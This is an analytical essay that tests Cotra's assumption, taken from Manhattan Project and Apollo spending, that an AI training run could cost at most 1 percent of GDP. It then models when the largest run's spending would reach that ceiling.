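In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Congressional Research Service (2009) put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, using annual spending figures from Hewlett and Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* uses the same history and gives a cost of $1.89 billion through the end of 1945.

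Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* gives nominal US GDP as $166 billion in 1942, $203 billion in 1943, and between $224 billion and $228 billion in each year from 1944 to 1946. Moneyzine is a personal finance site, not an authority on the war economy, but its figures are consistent with a 2017 study by Allen and Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, which put a cost of $2 billion at nearly 1 percent of GDP in 1945.

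The $2.2 billion total was 0.98 percent of GDP in 1944, and the smaller Brookings total was 0.84 percent. Even in 1942, when the economy was at its smallest during the project, $2.2 billion was only 1.3 percent of GDP. Adding up each year's share would not produce 1.7 percent either, because the sum must be between 1.0 and 1.3 percent however the spending was spread over the five years.

The Congressional Research Service puts the peak-year share at 0.4 percent, which implies that the project spent about $900 million that year. It dates the peak to 1946, which is hard to believe because Japan surrendered in August 1945. Brookings puts the peak in 1944, and a graph of monthly expenses in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also peaks around 1944 and drops quickly after the fall of 1945. The difference between the two totals leaves only about $300 million for 1946. The mistake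 hardly affects the share, because GDP in 1944 and 1946 differed by little more than 1 percent.

A cost of $2.2 billion is 1.7 percent of GDP if GDP is about $129 billion. US GDP was about that size in 1941, the year before the project began, so Cotra may have divided the total cost by that year's GDP. The quoted passage does not give a base year. If she used 1941, her arithmetic is correct but the comparison is misleading, because wartime growth made GDP almost three quarters larger by 1944. Inflation cannot explain the difference, since adjusting the cost and GDP by the same price index leaves the ratio unchanged.

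### Apollo

The cost of Apollo depends on what one includes. The Congressional Research Service uses NASA's figure of $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973, and notes that analysts disagree about when the program began and ended. Some count Skylab, a space station launched with leftover Apollo hardware, or the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight with the Soviet Union. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, rebuilt the cost history from the budget documents NASA gave Congress and found $20.6 billion in direct costs, or $25.8 billion including facility construction, operations and the tracking network. NASA's final calculation in 1973 was about $25.4 billion.

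Cotra's figure covers only the four peak years, so checking it requires annual data. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, on a private history site, lists funding for each fiscal year through 1969. The early entries match those in Apollo Explorer's copy of the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*. Funding rose from $617 million in 1963 to $2.2 billion in 1964 and peaked at just under $3 billion in 1966. The four most expensive years were 1965 to 1968, when Apollo received $11.1 billion in total.

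Carey's 2018 post on computing trends, which also compares AI spending with these two projects, gives US GDP in 1966 as $815 billion. Apollo's four peak years therefore cost 1.4 percent of that year's GDP, or an average of 0.34 percent a year. Spending in 1966 alone was 0.36 percent of GDP, in line with the 0.4 percent that the Congressional Research Service reports for the peak year.

The table uses GDP in 1944 for the Manhattan Project and in 1966 for Apollo.

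| Project and period | Total cost | Peak-year share of GDP | Total as a share of one year's GDP | Average per year | Cotra's figure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.20 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Apollo, four peak years, 1965–68 | $11.1 billion | 0.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.34 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Apollo, 1960–73, direct costs | $19.4 billion | 0.4 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.17 percent | — |
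| Apollo, 1960–73, with facilities and operations | $25.8 billion | — | 3.2 percent | 0.23 percent | — |

### Where could 3.6 percent come from?

One possible explanation is that Cotra counted all of NASA's spending. Apollo received about two thirds of the agency's funding in 1966 but only 17 percent in 1963, so including the rest can make a large difference. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* estimates that Apollo and related programs took three fifths of the space budget over thirteen years.

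Measured against GDP in the same years, however, even NASA's entire budget falls short of Cotra's figure. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a copy of a NASA monograph, the agency's budget peaked at $5.2 billion in 1965. Four years at that level would cost $20.8 billion, or 2.6 percent of GDP in 1966. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, use a higher peak-year share for NASA of about 0.8 percent. Four years at that share would total only 3.2 percent. Cotra's figure implies an average of 0.9 percent a year, which is higher than even Berg and Ho's peak.

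Indirect costs do not account for the difference either. They raise Dreier's total for the whole program by a quarter. If they raised the cost of the peak years by the same proportion, those years would cost 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, less than half of Cotra's figure.

The cost of the entire program comes closer. Dreier's $25.8 billion is 3.6 percent of about $717 billion, roughly US GDP in 1964 or 1965. NASA's $19.4 billion is 3.6 percent of about $539 billion, roughly US GDP in 1960, when spending on Apollo began. Using 1960 would be similar to using 1941 for the Manhattan Project, since both divide the full cost by GDP at or just before the start. NASA's whole budget would also fit with an early base year, because four years at $5.2 billion a year is 3.6 percent of about $578 billion, which is between US GDP in 1961 and 1962. Three different combinations give the same percentage, which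 is a reason not to put much trust in any of them.

If Cotra used the cost of the whole program, the 3.6 percent covers fourteen years of work, an average of about 0.26 percent a year. The quoted passage does not show which calculation she made, so these explanations are guesses. Apollo's own funding in its four peak years, $11.1 billion, is too small to reach 3.6 percent with any of these base years, since it is only about 2.1 percent of GDP even in 1960.

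### State projects with a goal and an end

Governments paid for both projects, and neither had to earn back its cost. Both were responses to the threat of a rival. Scientists urged the United States to speed up atomic research because they feared that Germany was building a bomb. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union became the first country to send a person into space. The Congressional Research Service also stresses that each project had a single, concrete goal and that the government was the customer for the result.

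The Manhattan Project shows how far this could loosen the usual limits on spending. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project ended up costing nearly fifteen times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to give the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the work, while knowing almost nothing about it. A company that wanted to raise a similar sum would have to tell its lenders more about the project.

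Most of the money went to industry. In the Brookings breakdown, the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, accounts for $74 million, or about 4 percent of the total. The Oak Ridge and Hanford sites, which produced the uranium and plutonium, continued to operate after the war, so dividing the project's full cost among its first bombs would overstate the cost of each. Assigning the full price of a data center to one AI model would overstate the model's cost in a similar way.

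The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took a high share of GDP for only a few years. Reaching the goal removed the main reason to keep spending. The government transferred the Manhattan Project's work to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Apollo's funding was already falling when Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969, and NASA told Congress in 1973 that it needed no more money for the program.

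### How other undertakings change the range

The Congressional Research Service calculated the cost of federal research on energy technology in the same way. The program grew after the 1973 oil crisis, and President Carter called the effort to deal with the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but even in the peak year, 1980, the program cost only 0.1 percent of GDP. The government was funding technology that companies and households would have to buy, and it had several goals, including a more diverse energy supply, commercial success and less pollution.

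In total, however, energy research cost more than either of the other projects, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. The total is large because the program lasted 35 years, from 1974 to 2008, so it is little help in estimating the most a country would commit to technology in a single year.

Spending on nuclear weapons after 1945 suggests a higher limit. Carey cites Allen and Chan's figures that nuclear weapons averaged 30 percent of US defense spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defense spending was 15 percent of GDP in 1952. Carey multiplies the two to get 4.5 percent of GDP and treats this as the level for several years. That is probably too high for most of the period, since the Korean War had greatly increased the defense budget by 1952. Still, the government was willing to spend considerably more on producing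 an arsenal than the 0.4 percent of GDP it had spent in the peak year of developing the bomb.

Infrastructure has also taken large shares of GDP, although the available figures are rough. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts US railroads at 6.0 percent of GDP in 1870 and telecommunications at 1.2 percent in 2000, both largely private, and the government-funded Interstate Highways at 2.0 percent in 1964. Its figures for the Second World War imply a GDP of about $3 trillion in 1944, in 2025 dollars, but those for the Manhattan Project imply about $4 trillion in 1945, even though nominal GDP differed by less than 2 percent between those years. Its 0.9 percent for the Manhattan Project also seems to be the cost of the whole project divided by a single year's GDP, while its 0.7 percent for Apollo is too high for one year of Apollo and must include other NASA spending.

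| Undertaking | Peak year | Share of GDP | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal energy research | 1980 | 0.1 percent | Congressional Research Service |
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.4 percent | Congressional Research Service, with the year corrected |
| Apollo | 1966 | 0.4 percent | Congressional Research Service |
| All of NASA | mid-1960s | 0.8 percent | Berg and Ho |
| Telecommunications | 2000 | 1.2 percent | Tunguz |
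| Interstate Highways | 1964 | 2.0 percent | Tunguz |
| Railroads | 1870 | 6.0 percent | Tunguz |

The choice of cases can thus change the answer by a factor of 60. But the railroad and telecommunications figures describe whole industries, in which many companies built separate lines and networks. If the largest railroad company had accounted for a tenth of the industry's spending, its share would have been 0.6 percent of GDP, not far from NASA's. The private examples show that investors can finance a very large buildout when they expect a return, but they are weaker evidence about how much a single organization could spend on a single project.

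### Carey's earlier comparison

In his July 2018 guest post for the research project AI Impacts, Carey used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to limit projections of AI spending, as Cotra did in the draft she finished two years later. He wanted to know how long the growth in computation that OpenAI had measured could continue, so he needed an upper limit on the cost of one AI experiment.

Carey wrote that the United States had spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during Apollo, so he supposed the government could spend at most 1 percent of GDP, then about $200 billion, on one experiment. For a private company he used a limit of $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Starting from an experiment that cost $10 million, he calculated that OpenAI's trend would reach the government limit in five to six years and the private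 limit about a year earlier.

His two historical shares are not comparable. He describes the 1 percent for the Manhattan Project as peak spending, but it comes from Allen and Chan, who divide three years of costs by 1945 GDP. The 0.5 percent for NASA is an annual share, based on $4.5 billion in 1966. If he had used annual shares for both, NASA's would have been the larger, at about 0.55 percent, and the limit would have been around $110 billion. The trend he was studying was so steep that this lower limit would have ended it only a few months earlier.

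Like Carey, Cotra sets the spending ceiling at 1 percent of GDP and cites the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents. It is unclear whether she took the comparison from him, and her historical percentages differ from his.

### Peak-year shares in an "AI Manhattan Project"

Berg and Ho returned to the comparison in July 2025, after a US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. They asked how large a training run such a project could produce if the government combined private companies' computing resources and invested a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They were not predicting or endorsing such a project.

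Berg and Ho used peak-year shares of 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for all of NASA during Apollo. At the size of the US economy in 2025, these come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Cotra's yearly averages would give similar amounts, $104 billion and $275 billion. The Apollo figures agree partly by accident, because Berg and Ho counted all of NASA and said so, while Cotra gives her percentage as the cost of Apollo, which is too high. Apollo alone would come to only about $122 billion a year, the same as the Manhattan Project.

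Berg and Ho based their calculation on the larger sum. They assumed the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. They also assumed that hardware would deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year. Running all the hardware for 100 days at 40 percent utilization would provide about 1.2e29 FLOP. A second estimate, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales to US companies, gave about 3e29 FLOP. They concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, might be possible by the end of 2027. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, a developer could not afford a run of that size until about 2035.

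Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought a determined government could supply it, but they were less sure about the rest of the plan. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and also cut off its chip supply. Researchers would also need time for smaller experiments before risking such a large run.

The $244 billion is an annual budget for building and equipping data centers, and most of what it buys would outlast the training run. Over three years the project would spend $732 billion, or 2.4 percent of one year's GDP, the measure Cotra uses for her historical examples. The run would occupy the hardware for only 100 days. If the hardware lasted four years, the period over which Berg and Ho write off existing chips, the run would use about 7 percent of that time. The run's share of the cost would be around $50 billion,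 or 0.16 percent of GDP.

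## Why 1 percent, why one country's GDP, and why for a single run?

Spending on training runs has to level off eventually, because at its recent growth rate it would exceed the size of the economy. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one new frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP by around the mid-2030s, Fortune reported. Cotra capped spending on a single run far below that, at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy.

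Cotra argues for this number only briefly. In the passage Hadshar quotes, she cites her figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo and then says she "assumed" a maximum of about 1 percent for a single training run. She gives no formula for deriving the limit from the project costs. When she posted the draft, she explained that she had mostly worked on the overall structure of the framework, so a round number here is not surprising. Epoch AI's study of training costs later treated $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, as an important threshold, but it took the 1 percent figure from her report, so it adds no independent support.

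### From the cost of a project to the cost of a run

The Manhattan and Apollo figures cover whole projects, while the ceiling covers only the computation for one training run. To compare them, we can divide the project figures by Cotra's ratio of project cost to final-run cost, which is 2 to 10. Her project costs of 1.7 to 3.6 percent of GDP then become 0.17 to 1.8 percent for the final run, or about $40 billion to $420 billion at 2021 GDP.

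The 1 percent ceiling is toward the top of this tenfold range, whose geometric midpoint is about 0.55 percent. To get exactly 1 percent, Cotra would have needed a ratio of 3.6 for Apollo or 1.7 for the Manhattan Project, and 1.7 is slightly below her own range for the ratio.

Historical spending records give lower totals than Cotra's for both projects, which makes the ceiling look even higher. The table shows the share of one year's GDP that each total implies for the final run.

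| Project and source of the total | Total | Final run at a ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Cotra | 1.7 percent | 0.85 percent | 0.34 percent | 0.17 percent |
| Apollo, four peak years, Cotra | 3.6 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.72 percent | 0.36 percent |
| Manhattan Project, spending records | 1.0 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Apollo, four peak years, spending records | 1.4 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.14 percent |
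| Apollo, whole program with facilities, spending records | 3.2 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.64 percent | 0.32 percent |

The recorded costs of the Manhattan Project and of Apollo's peak years are too low to give a training run of 1 percent of GDP at any ratio of project cost to run cost in Cotra's range. Apollo's full cost is high enough, but only if the project costs little more than three times as much as the run.

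If the final run takes 10 to 50 percent of a project's budget, a developer that spent 1 percent of GDP on that run would spend 2 to 10 percent on the whole project, or roughly $470 billion to $2.3 trillion at 2021 GDP. Spread over five years, as in the Manhattan Project, that is 0.4 to 2 percent of GDP a year. The lower figure equals the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached in their peak years, but the developer would have to sustain it for all five years. The upper figure is five times as high. For comparison, all private investment in the United States, including houses and factories, is usually less than a fifth of GDP.

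The available evidence suggests a ratio near the upper end. *Report on frontier model training*, published in 2023, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on GPT-4 in total, about 8 times the roughly $60 million it would have cost to rent the hardware for the final run on a long contract. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply a ratio of about 10 for computation alone. At a ratio of 8, even Cotra's figure for Apollo would allow for a final run costing only 0.45 percent of GDP.

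Cotra expected the ratio to fall. A company nearing the ceiling might already have paid for many of the necessary experiments while developing earlier products, but it would still want large-scale tests before risking hundreds of billions of dollars on one run.

### What a run at the ceiling would require

The length of a run also limits how much it can cost. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament, quoted by Hadshar, noted general agreement that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise. The team suggested that this might cap spending on a single experiment, because a developer can do only so much computation in parallel and a data center can be only so large.

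The ceiling of 1 percent of GDP is high for a single training run. In the national AI project that Berg and Ho studied, the run would use only about 7 percent of the hardware's life. For that share of the data centers' cost to reach 1 percent of GDP, the data centers would have to cost about 15 percent of GDP, or about $4.5 trillion for the US in 2025. The project would spend about a sixth of that over three years.

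Cotra based her prices on renting chips, and a rental price covers only the time used. A run at the ceiling would therefore need much more hardware than if the developer charged the full purchase price to that run and treated the equipment as worthless afterward. The rental price also includes the owner's profit, so the hardware would cost somewhat less than 15 percent of GDP. The developer would not have to own all of it, but someone would need to have built it and found other customers for it, which would require an AI industry that is already very large. Heim made a similar point to Fortune, saying that the capabilities would "need to be quite good" to justify spending 1 percent of GDP on a single run.

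The ceiling could still be reached, because the developer would need only one such run, not one every year. A one-time expense of 1 percent of GDP is easier to bear than an annual one, so a past project's total cost is a fairer comparison than its yearly average.

### One country or the whole world?

Soon after Cotra shared the draft, a reader questioned basing the spending ceiling on one country's GDP. The companies likely to train the largest models are multinational, and their fortunes may depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The reader estimated that using world GDP would raise the ceiling by at most two or three doublings. At a two-year doubling time, spending could then grow for another four to six years before leveling off.

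The lower end of that estimate is more realistic. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so using world GDP instead of US GDP raises the ceiling about fourfold, or two doublings. A third doubling would require the largest national economy to be only an eighth of the world's. The reader's main estimate was also about fourfold, even if the world economy split into blocs, where Alphabet might dominate everywhere except China and Baidu, a Chinese technology company, would lead there.

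Cotra replied that she had considered using world GDP, but that doing so made her want to lower the percentage. She expected less coordination across the whole world than within something the size of a nation, even as companies became more global. She chose national GDP because it offered more points of reference, since economic historians measure projects such as Apollo against the economy of the country that paid for them.

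Her reply is reasonable about the level of the ceiling. One percent of US GDP is about 0.25 percent of world GDP, and describing the ceiling one way or the other doesn't change what a developer can spend today. The reader's objection holds only if a global company could raise the same share of world output as the US government once raised of US output.

International science projects offer some evidence against that. Another team in the forecasting tournament thought several countries might jointly fund a very large AI project, and compared it to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Both show that governments can cooperate on expensive equipment for decades, but both cost far less than Apollo, even though the participating countries together have a much larger economy than the United States had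 in the 1960s.

If China's economy overtook that of the United States, the spending ceiling would depend on Chinese GDP from then on, even for an American company whose resources had not changed. A measure based on the GDP of the leading developer's home country, or on the size of the company itself, would avoid this problem.

### A company in place of a government

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were government projects, but Cotra's forecast for the years up to 2040 is about a private company. A government can tax and borrow against future taxes. In ordinary years the US government spends about a fifth of GDP, so 1 percent of GDP is a twentieth of its annual budget. To spend the same amount, a company worth $1 trillion, about the value of the largest technology firms when Cotra was writing, would have to commit almost a quarter of its market value.

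On the other hand, a government has many other obligations, such as welfare and an army. The reader who proposed world GDP pointed out that Alphabet does not have to pay for these, so it could devote a much larger share of its resources to building transformative AI. But Alphabet also has far fewer resources than an entire economy. The reader guessed that these differences would roughly cancel out and leave about 1 percent of total GDP available for very large projects. This is only an intuition, but it shows that someone who disagreed with Cotra about the base could still accept her percentage.

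Cotra estimates that a company worth $1 trillion could raise $200 billion to $600 billion from its cash and new borrowing. If it spent between a tenth and half of that money on the final training run, the run would cost $20 billion to $300 billion, or 0.09 to 1.3 percent of US GDP in 2021. The company could reach the 1 percent ceiling only by borrowing close to the maximum and spending at least two fifths of the money on the final run.

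If AI progress doubled the leading company's share of the economy, the range would be about 0.17 to 2.6 percent, close to the range implied by her figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A company could then plausibly provide the money instead of the government, although this depends on how concentrated the economy becomes.

Most of a company's revenue goes to the costs of its existing business. Only the remainder, along with cash reserves and new borrowing, is available for a training run. Alphabet's revenue of more than $233 billion in 2021 can therefore make the ceiling seem easier to reach than it is.

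A ceiling in dollars also doesn't account for a government's power to press a chipmaker to sell at close to cost, which would let the same budget buy much more computation. One commenter on Cotra's model guessed that Nvidia could break even on an H100, a chip it sold for $33,000, at a price of $1,500. At that price, a dollar would buy 22 times as much computation, a gain equal to about nine years of growth in spending if spending doubled every two years. The guess is too optimistic, because it is based on a cheaper Nvidia product with a processor of similar size and ignores costs such as the H100's more expensive memory. Still, the prices a government could negotiate might matter as much as the percentage of GDP it was willing to spend.

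The United States ran only one Manhattan Project, but several companies might try to build a transformative model at the same time. If three of them each spent 1 percent of GDP on a final run, their projects would together cost between 6 and 30 percent of GDP. Rivalry gives each company a reason to spend more, but the companies also compete for the same lenders, chips and electricity. The 1 percent ceiling is easier to defend for a single dominant company, or for a government that has combined several companies' resources, than for one competitor among many.

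### What would a rational company spend?

In the same exchange, Cotra said she felt "pretty uncertain" about basing the ceiling on GDP and saw much room for a more detailed projection of what a company would be willing to spend. She suggested starting with the value that a transformative model would create for the world, which follows fairly directly from how such a model is defined, and then estimating how much of that value the company would capture as profit. The projection would also need the size of the leading company over time, based either on the world economy or on the profits from smaller models. One could then work out how much a rational company should invest.

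Allowing for the chance of failure, the most a company could spend on the whole project and still expect to break even is:

maximum spending = probability of success × share of value captured × value created

The tenfold faster growth in Cotra's definition gives a rough estimate of the value. The world economy would grow by about 32 percent a year instead of 3 percent, and the extra output in the first year would be about 29 percent of world GDP, or 1.2 times US GDP. A company that was certain to succeed and captured 1 percent of this gain would earn 1.2 percent of US GDP that year. That would pay for a training run at the 1 percent ceiling, but not also for the rest of the project.

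With only a one in ten chance of success, the company would have to capture about 10 percent of the first year's gain to justify the same spending. But the extra output would more than double in the second year and keep growing, so a company that expected to profit for several years could justify much more. Depending on the odds, the captured share and the number of years, the method can produce a limit well below 1 percent of GDP or many times that. It replaces one uncertain number with several, though each is something a company would need to consider.

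The calculation also shows why Cotra's sketch should include the size of the company. An investment can be worth making but too large to finance. When the expected profit is very high, the most a company can spend depends mainly on how much lenders and shareholders will provide, and less on the size of the payoff.

The reader welcomed this approach but doubted that funders would decide how much to spend by calculating profit. Microsoft, for example, had made one of its owners very rich, and he gave a substantial part of the company's value to global development, which did little for Microsoft's earnings. If the money for transformative AI came from a budget for altruism or exploration, spending could exceed what a rational investor would pay.

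Cotra agreed that companies might not spend the rational amount, but she expected them to spend too little rather than too much. Transformative AI could be profitable on an unprecedented scale, and a company might be unable to raise as much capital as the opportunity justified.

Cotra has the better argument for runs near the ceiling. A donor who gave away a $100 billion fortune would cover less than half of a $233 billion run, and a much smaller part of the whole project. Most of the money would have to come from people who expected a return. The reader's argument applies better to runs costing a few billion dollars, which a wealthy founder or an enthusiastic board could approve without a convincing business case.

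### Is the ceiling too high or too low?

In her personal assessment, Hadshar also treated the Manhattan Project and Apollo as an upper bound, not a median. A government might make a similar effort to build AI, or it might never get involved. A company could spend 1 percent of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated, which may or may not happen. She agreed that spending was unlikely to exceed 1 percent, but her median guess was lower.

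Cotra's wording supports this objection. She describes 1 percent as the maximum that spending on a single run could reach, yet the best-guess version of the model treats it as the level that spending will approach. A forecaster could accept 1 percent as the maximum and still expect spending to level off at 0.3 percent. Dividing by the project-to-run ratio also supports the objection, since the middle of the range is then 0.55 percent with Cotra's project costs and about 0.26 percent with the recorded costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo's peak years.

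The case for a higher ceiling depends on how much a transformative model would be worth. Apollo produced prestige and some useful technology, whereas a transformative model would by definition speed up the whole economy's growth. Railroad companies together invested several percent of GDP in the nineteenth century for a much smaller gain. One team of forecasters also mentioned competition between the United States and China. If both governments considered that race vital to their security, 1 percent of GDP might seem a modest price, as heavy US spending on nuclear weapons after 1945 suggests.

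Some forecasters went further. Hadshar quotes one team describing a forecast in which AI causes an economic explosion and makes almost unlimited resources available for the largest project. Another team thought AI models might produce a large fraction of world GDP by 2050, which would make it sensible for companies or states to invest very large sums in them.

These scenarios support a higher ceiling less than they seem to, because a transformative model creates wealth too late to pay for its own training. Only profits and growth from earlier, less capable systems can raise the ceiling in time. They might raise it considerably, but by less than a full economic explosion would.

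The size of the potential reward also does more to show that a developer would want to spend over 1 percent of GDP than that it could. A government could, since governments have spent larger shares of GDP on defense. A private company would need either a much larger share of the economy than technology companies had in 2020 or investors willing to risk an extraordinary sum on one project. The 1 percent ceiling is therefore more likely to be too high than too low if the developer is a company acting alone. Spending above 1 percent is much more plausible if a government takes over the effort or guarantees the company's debts.

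Raising the ceiling from 0.17 to 1.8 percent of GDP increases the computation a developer can eventually afford by about a factor of ten. At Cotra's rate, computing prices would take a little over eight years to fall by the same factor.

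## When does spending reach the ceiling?

With Cotra's inputs, spending on the largest training run reaches the ceiling of 1 percent of US GDP in about 2042 if it keeps doubling every 2 years, or about 2047 if it keeps doubling every 2.5 years. Accounts of the model give both doubling times. If growth instead slows gradually from these initial rates, spending reaches 90 percent of the ceiling in about 2049 or 2056, respectively.

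All four dates are calculations from Cotra's inputs. In the passages Hadshar quotes, Cotra describes long-run growth but names no year in which spending reaches the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the 2022 guide to her report, doesn't give one either. The model would have several such dates anyway, because Cotra published best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast.

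### The ceiling rises with the economy

The ceiling of 1 percent of GDP rises each year as the economy grows. Cotra assumed that the largest national economy would grow by 3 percent a year after inflation, which she described as similar to average US growth over the last few decades. US GDP was about $21.4 trillion in 2020, so at that rate it would reach $24.8 trillion in 2025, which puts that year's ceiling at about $248 billion in 2020 dollars. The ceiling rises to $333 billion in 2035, $448 billion in 2045 and $2.3 trillion in 2100.

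Berg and Ho's estimate that 0.8 percent of GDP was about $244 billion in 2025 provides a check on the starting figure. It implies a ceiling, at 1 percent of GDP, of about $305 billion in 2025 dollars. Inflation since 2020 accounts for most of the difference from the starting figure.

### If spending doubles at a constant rate

Suppose that spending keeps doubling every *d* years until it meets the ceiling. With *t* as the number of years after 2025, the two meet when:

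$1 billion × 2^(*t*/*d*) = 1 percent × GDP in 2025 × 1.03^*t*

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(248) / (ln 2/*d* − ln 1.03)

The ceiling in 2025 is 248 times spending, so spending would have to double almost eight times to reach a ceiling that stayed at $248 billion. With a two-year doubling time, that would take about 16 years. Because the ceiling rises too, the ratio halves only every 2.2 years, and spending reaches the ceiling after 17.4 years, in about 2042, at $415 billion. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the ratio halves every 2.8 years, and spending reaches the ceiling in about 2047, at $480 billion.

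This calculation implies an oddly sudden slowdown in spending growth. With the two-year doubling time, the cost of the largest run would rise by about $120 billion in the year before it reaches the ceiling and by only about $12 billion in the year after. Limits on how much a company could borrow, or how many chips it could buy, would probably start to slow its spending well before it reached 1 percent of GDP.

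### If growth slows gradually

Cotra intended spending to level off gradually rather than stop suddenly, and Hadshar notes that her doubling time lengthens near the ceiling. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim writes that Cotra modeled all three inputs (the price of computation, spending and algorithmic progress) as logistic curves. These S-shaped curves grow almost exponentially at first and then flatten as they approach a limit.

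Heim's description is secondhand and doesn't include a formula, so the exact curve for spending is uncertain. A natural choice is to let spending's share of the ceiling, *s*, follow a logistic curve:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 247*e*^(−*kt*)), where *k* = ln 2/*d* − ln 1.03

The model sets spending at $1 billion in 2025. The share grows at a rate of *k* at first, and its growth rate then falls as spending nears the ceiling, staying proportional to the room left. The rate is a tenth below *k* when spending is at a tenth of the ceiling, and half of *k* when spending is at half the ceiling. The table shows when spending reaches each level and how long it would take to double from there at its current growth rate.

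| Share of the ceiling | Year, starting at 2 years | Doubling time by then | Year, starting at 2.5 years | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2035 | 2.2 years | 2038 | 2.7 years |
| 50 percent | 2042 | 3.7 years | 2047 | 4.5 years |
| 90 percent | 2049 | 11 years | 2056 | 13 years |
| 99 percent | 2057 | 21 years | 2066 | 22 years |

On this curve, spending is at half the ceiling in the year when constant doubling would have reached the ceiling, and it takes another seven to nine years to get to 90 percent. A logistic curve never reaches its limit, so a saturation date has to be defined by a threshold. Ninety percent is reasonable because most of the slowdown is over by then. An 80 percent threshold would make both dates about three years earlier.

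Whether spending slows abruptly or gradually matters less for the forecast than these dates suggest. The two versions of the schedule differ by at most a factor of two, and by that much only around the crossing date. Falling prices make up for a difference of that size in two and a half years.

The logistic curve also fits Cotra's estimate that a company might spend about $100 billion on a run in 2040. Spending on this curve reaches $124 billion that year if it initially doubles every two years, and $55 billion if it initially doubles every 2.5 years. An initial doubling time of 2.1 years would give almost exactly $100 billion.

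Other curves would give very different dates. If growth slowed in proportion to the number of doublings left before the ceiling, instead of the amount of money left, it would start to slow at once. With an initial doubling time of two years, spending would not reach 90 percent of the ceiling until about 2094. But the largest run in 2040 would then cost only $38 billion, well short of Cotra's $100 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar's personal assessment, refers to the Manhattan and Apollo projects as "anchors for 2100". The phrase more likely refers to the last year of the forecast, by which time spending would have been close to the ceiling for decades, than to the year when spending first gets close.

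### How much do the inputs change the date?

The next table repeats the calculation for other starting values and ceilings. A ceiling of 4 percent of US GDP is roughly 1 percent of world GDP. The 0.17 percent ceiling is the lowest that Cotra's megaproject costs and project-to-run ratio imply for a final run. In each cell, the first year is for an initial doubling time of 2 years and the second is for 2.5 years.

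| Spending in 2025 | Ceiling, share of US GDP | Crossing with constant doubling | 90 percent of the ceiling with a gradual slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percent | 2042, 2047 | 2049, 2056 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 percent | 2040, 2044 | 2047, 2053 |
| $1 billion | 0.17 percent | 2037, 2040 | 2044, 2049 |
| $1 billion | 2 percent | 2045, 2050 | 2052, 2059 |
| $1 billion | 4 percent | 2047, 2053 | 2054, 2062 |
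| $300 million | 1 percent | 2046, 2052 | 2053, 2061 |

If the ceiling is halved, spending reaches it only two to three years earlier, because exponentially growing spending takes about one doubling to rise from half the original ceiling to the full amount. The lower ceiling also means a developer can afford less computation in every later year, so the earlier date does not indicate faster progress.

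The doubling time matters more. Lengthening it from 2 to 2.5 years delays the crossing by about five years, the same delay as raising the ceiling almost fivefold. Faster doubling can make up for a lower start. Epoch AI's study of training costs projected spending of $380 million in 2025, doubling every 18 months. On those figures, the largest run would reach Cotra's ceiling in about 2040.

The economy's growth rate has little effect on when spending reaches the ceiling but a large effect on how much is spent afterward. If GDP grew by 2 percent a year instead of 3, spending would reach the ceiling about a year earlier, but the ceiling in 2100 would be about $1 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion.

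With the superforecasters' inputs that Hadshar used, the largest run in 2100 would cost about $17 billion, less than 1 percent of the ceiling. Spending would not reach the ceiling until late in the twenty-second century. Whether the ceiling is 0.5 or 2 percent of GDP therefore makes no practical difference to a forecast based on those inputs.

### What happens after spending saturates?

Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows with the economy and doubles only about every 23 years. On the logistic curve with an initial doubling time of two years, spending doubles almost nine times between 2025 and 2050 but only a little over twice in the following fifty years.

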